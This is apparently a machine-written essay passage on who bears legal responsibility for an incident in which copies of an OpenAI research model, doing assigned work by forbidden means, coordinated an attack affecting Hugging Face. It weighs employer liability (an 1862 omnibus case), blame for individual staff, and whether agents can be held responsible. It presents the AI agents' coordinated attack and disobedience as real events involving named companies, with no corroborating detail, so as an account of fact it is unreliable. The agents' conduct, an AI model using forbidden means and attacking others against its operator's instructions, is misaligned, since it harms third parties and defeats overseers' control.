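The law that makes employers liable for their workers' acts may be a better model, because it can cover acts the employer has forbidden. In 1862 English judges held the London General Omnibus Company liable for an accident that one of its drivers had caused by obstructing a rival's bus, although the company had told its drivers not to do this. Like the driver, the July agents were doing work a company had given them, by means it had forbidden. Software is not an employee, so a court might reject the comparison, but it could decide the matter without asking what the agents believed or felt.

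Responsibility includes blame as well as compensation. Hugging Face could have a claim against OpenAI even if everyone at OpenAI had taken reasonable care. Blame for people at the company, such as the staff who let the June test continue and the managers who decided what they had to report, depends on what each of them knew and could have done. Naming OpenAI is enough for a compensation claim, but an inquiry into blame has to identify individuals, just as the judges at Nuremberg could not stop at naming Germany.

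It would be harder to hold the agents responsible. Many of the copies that took part, including those that had coordinated the attack, stopped running on 12 July. OpenAI can retrain or withdraw the research model, which may protect other people, but that is closer to repairing a machine than to punishing a culprit. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers but had no way to ask the model to account for itself.
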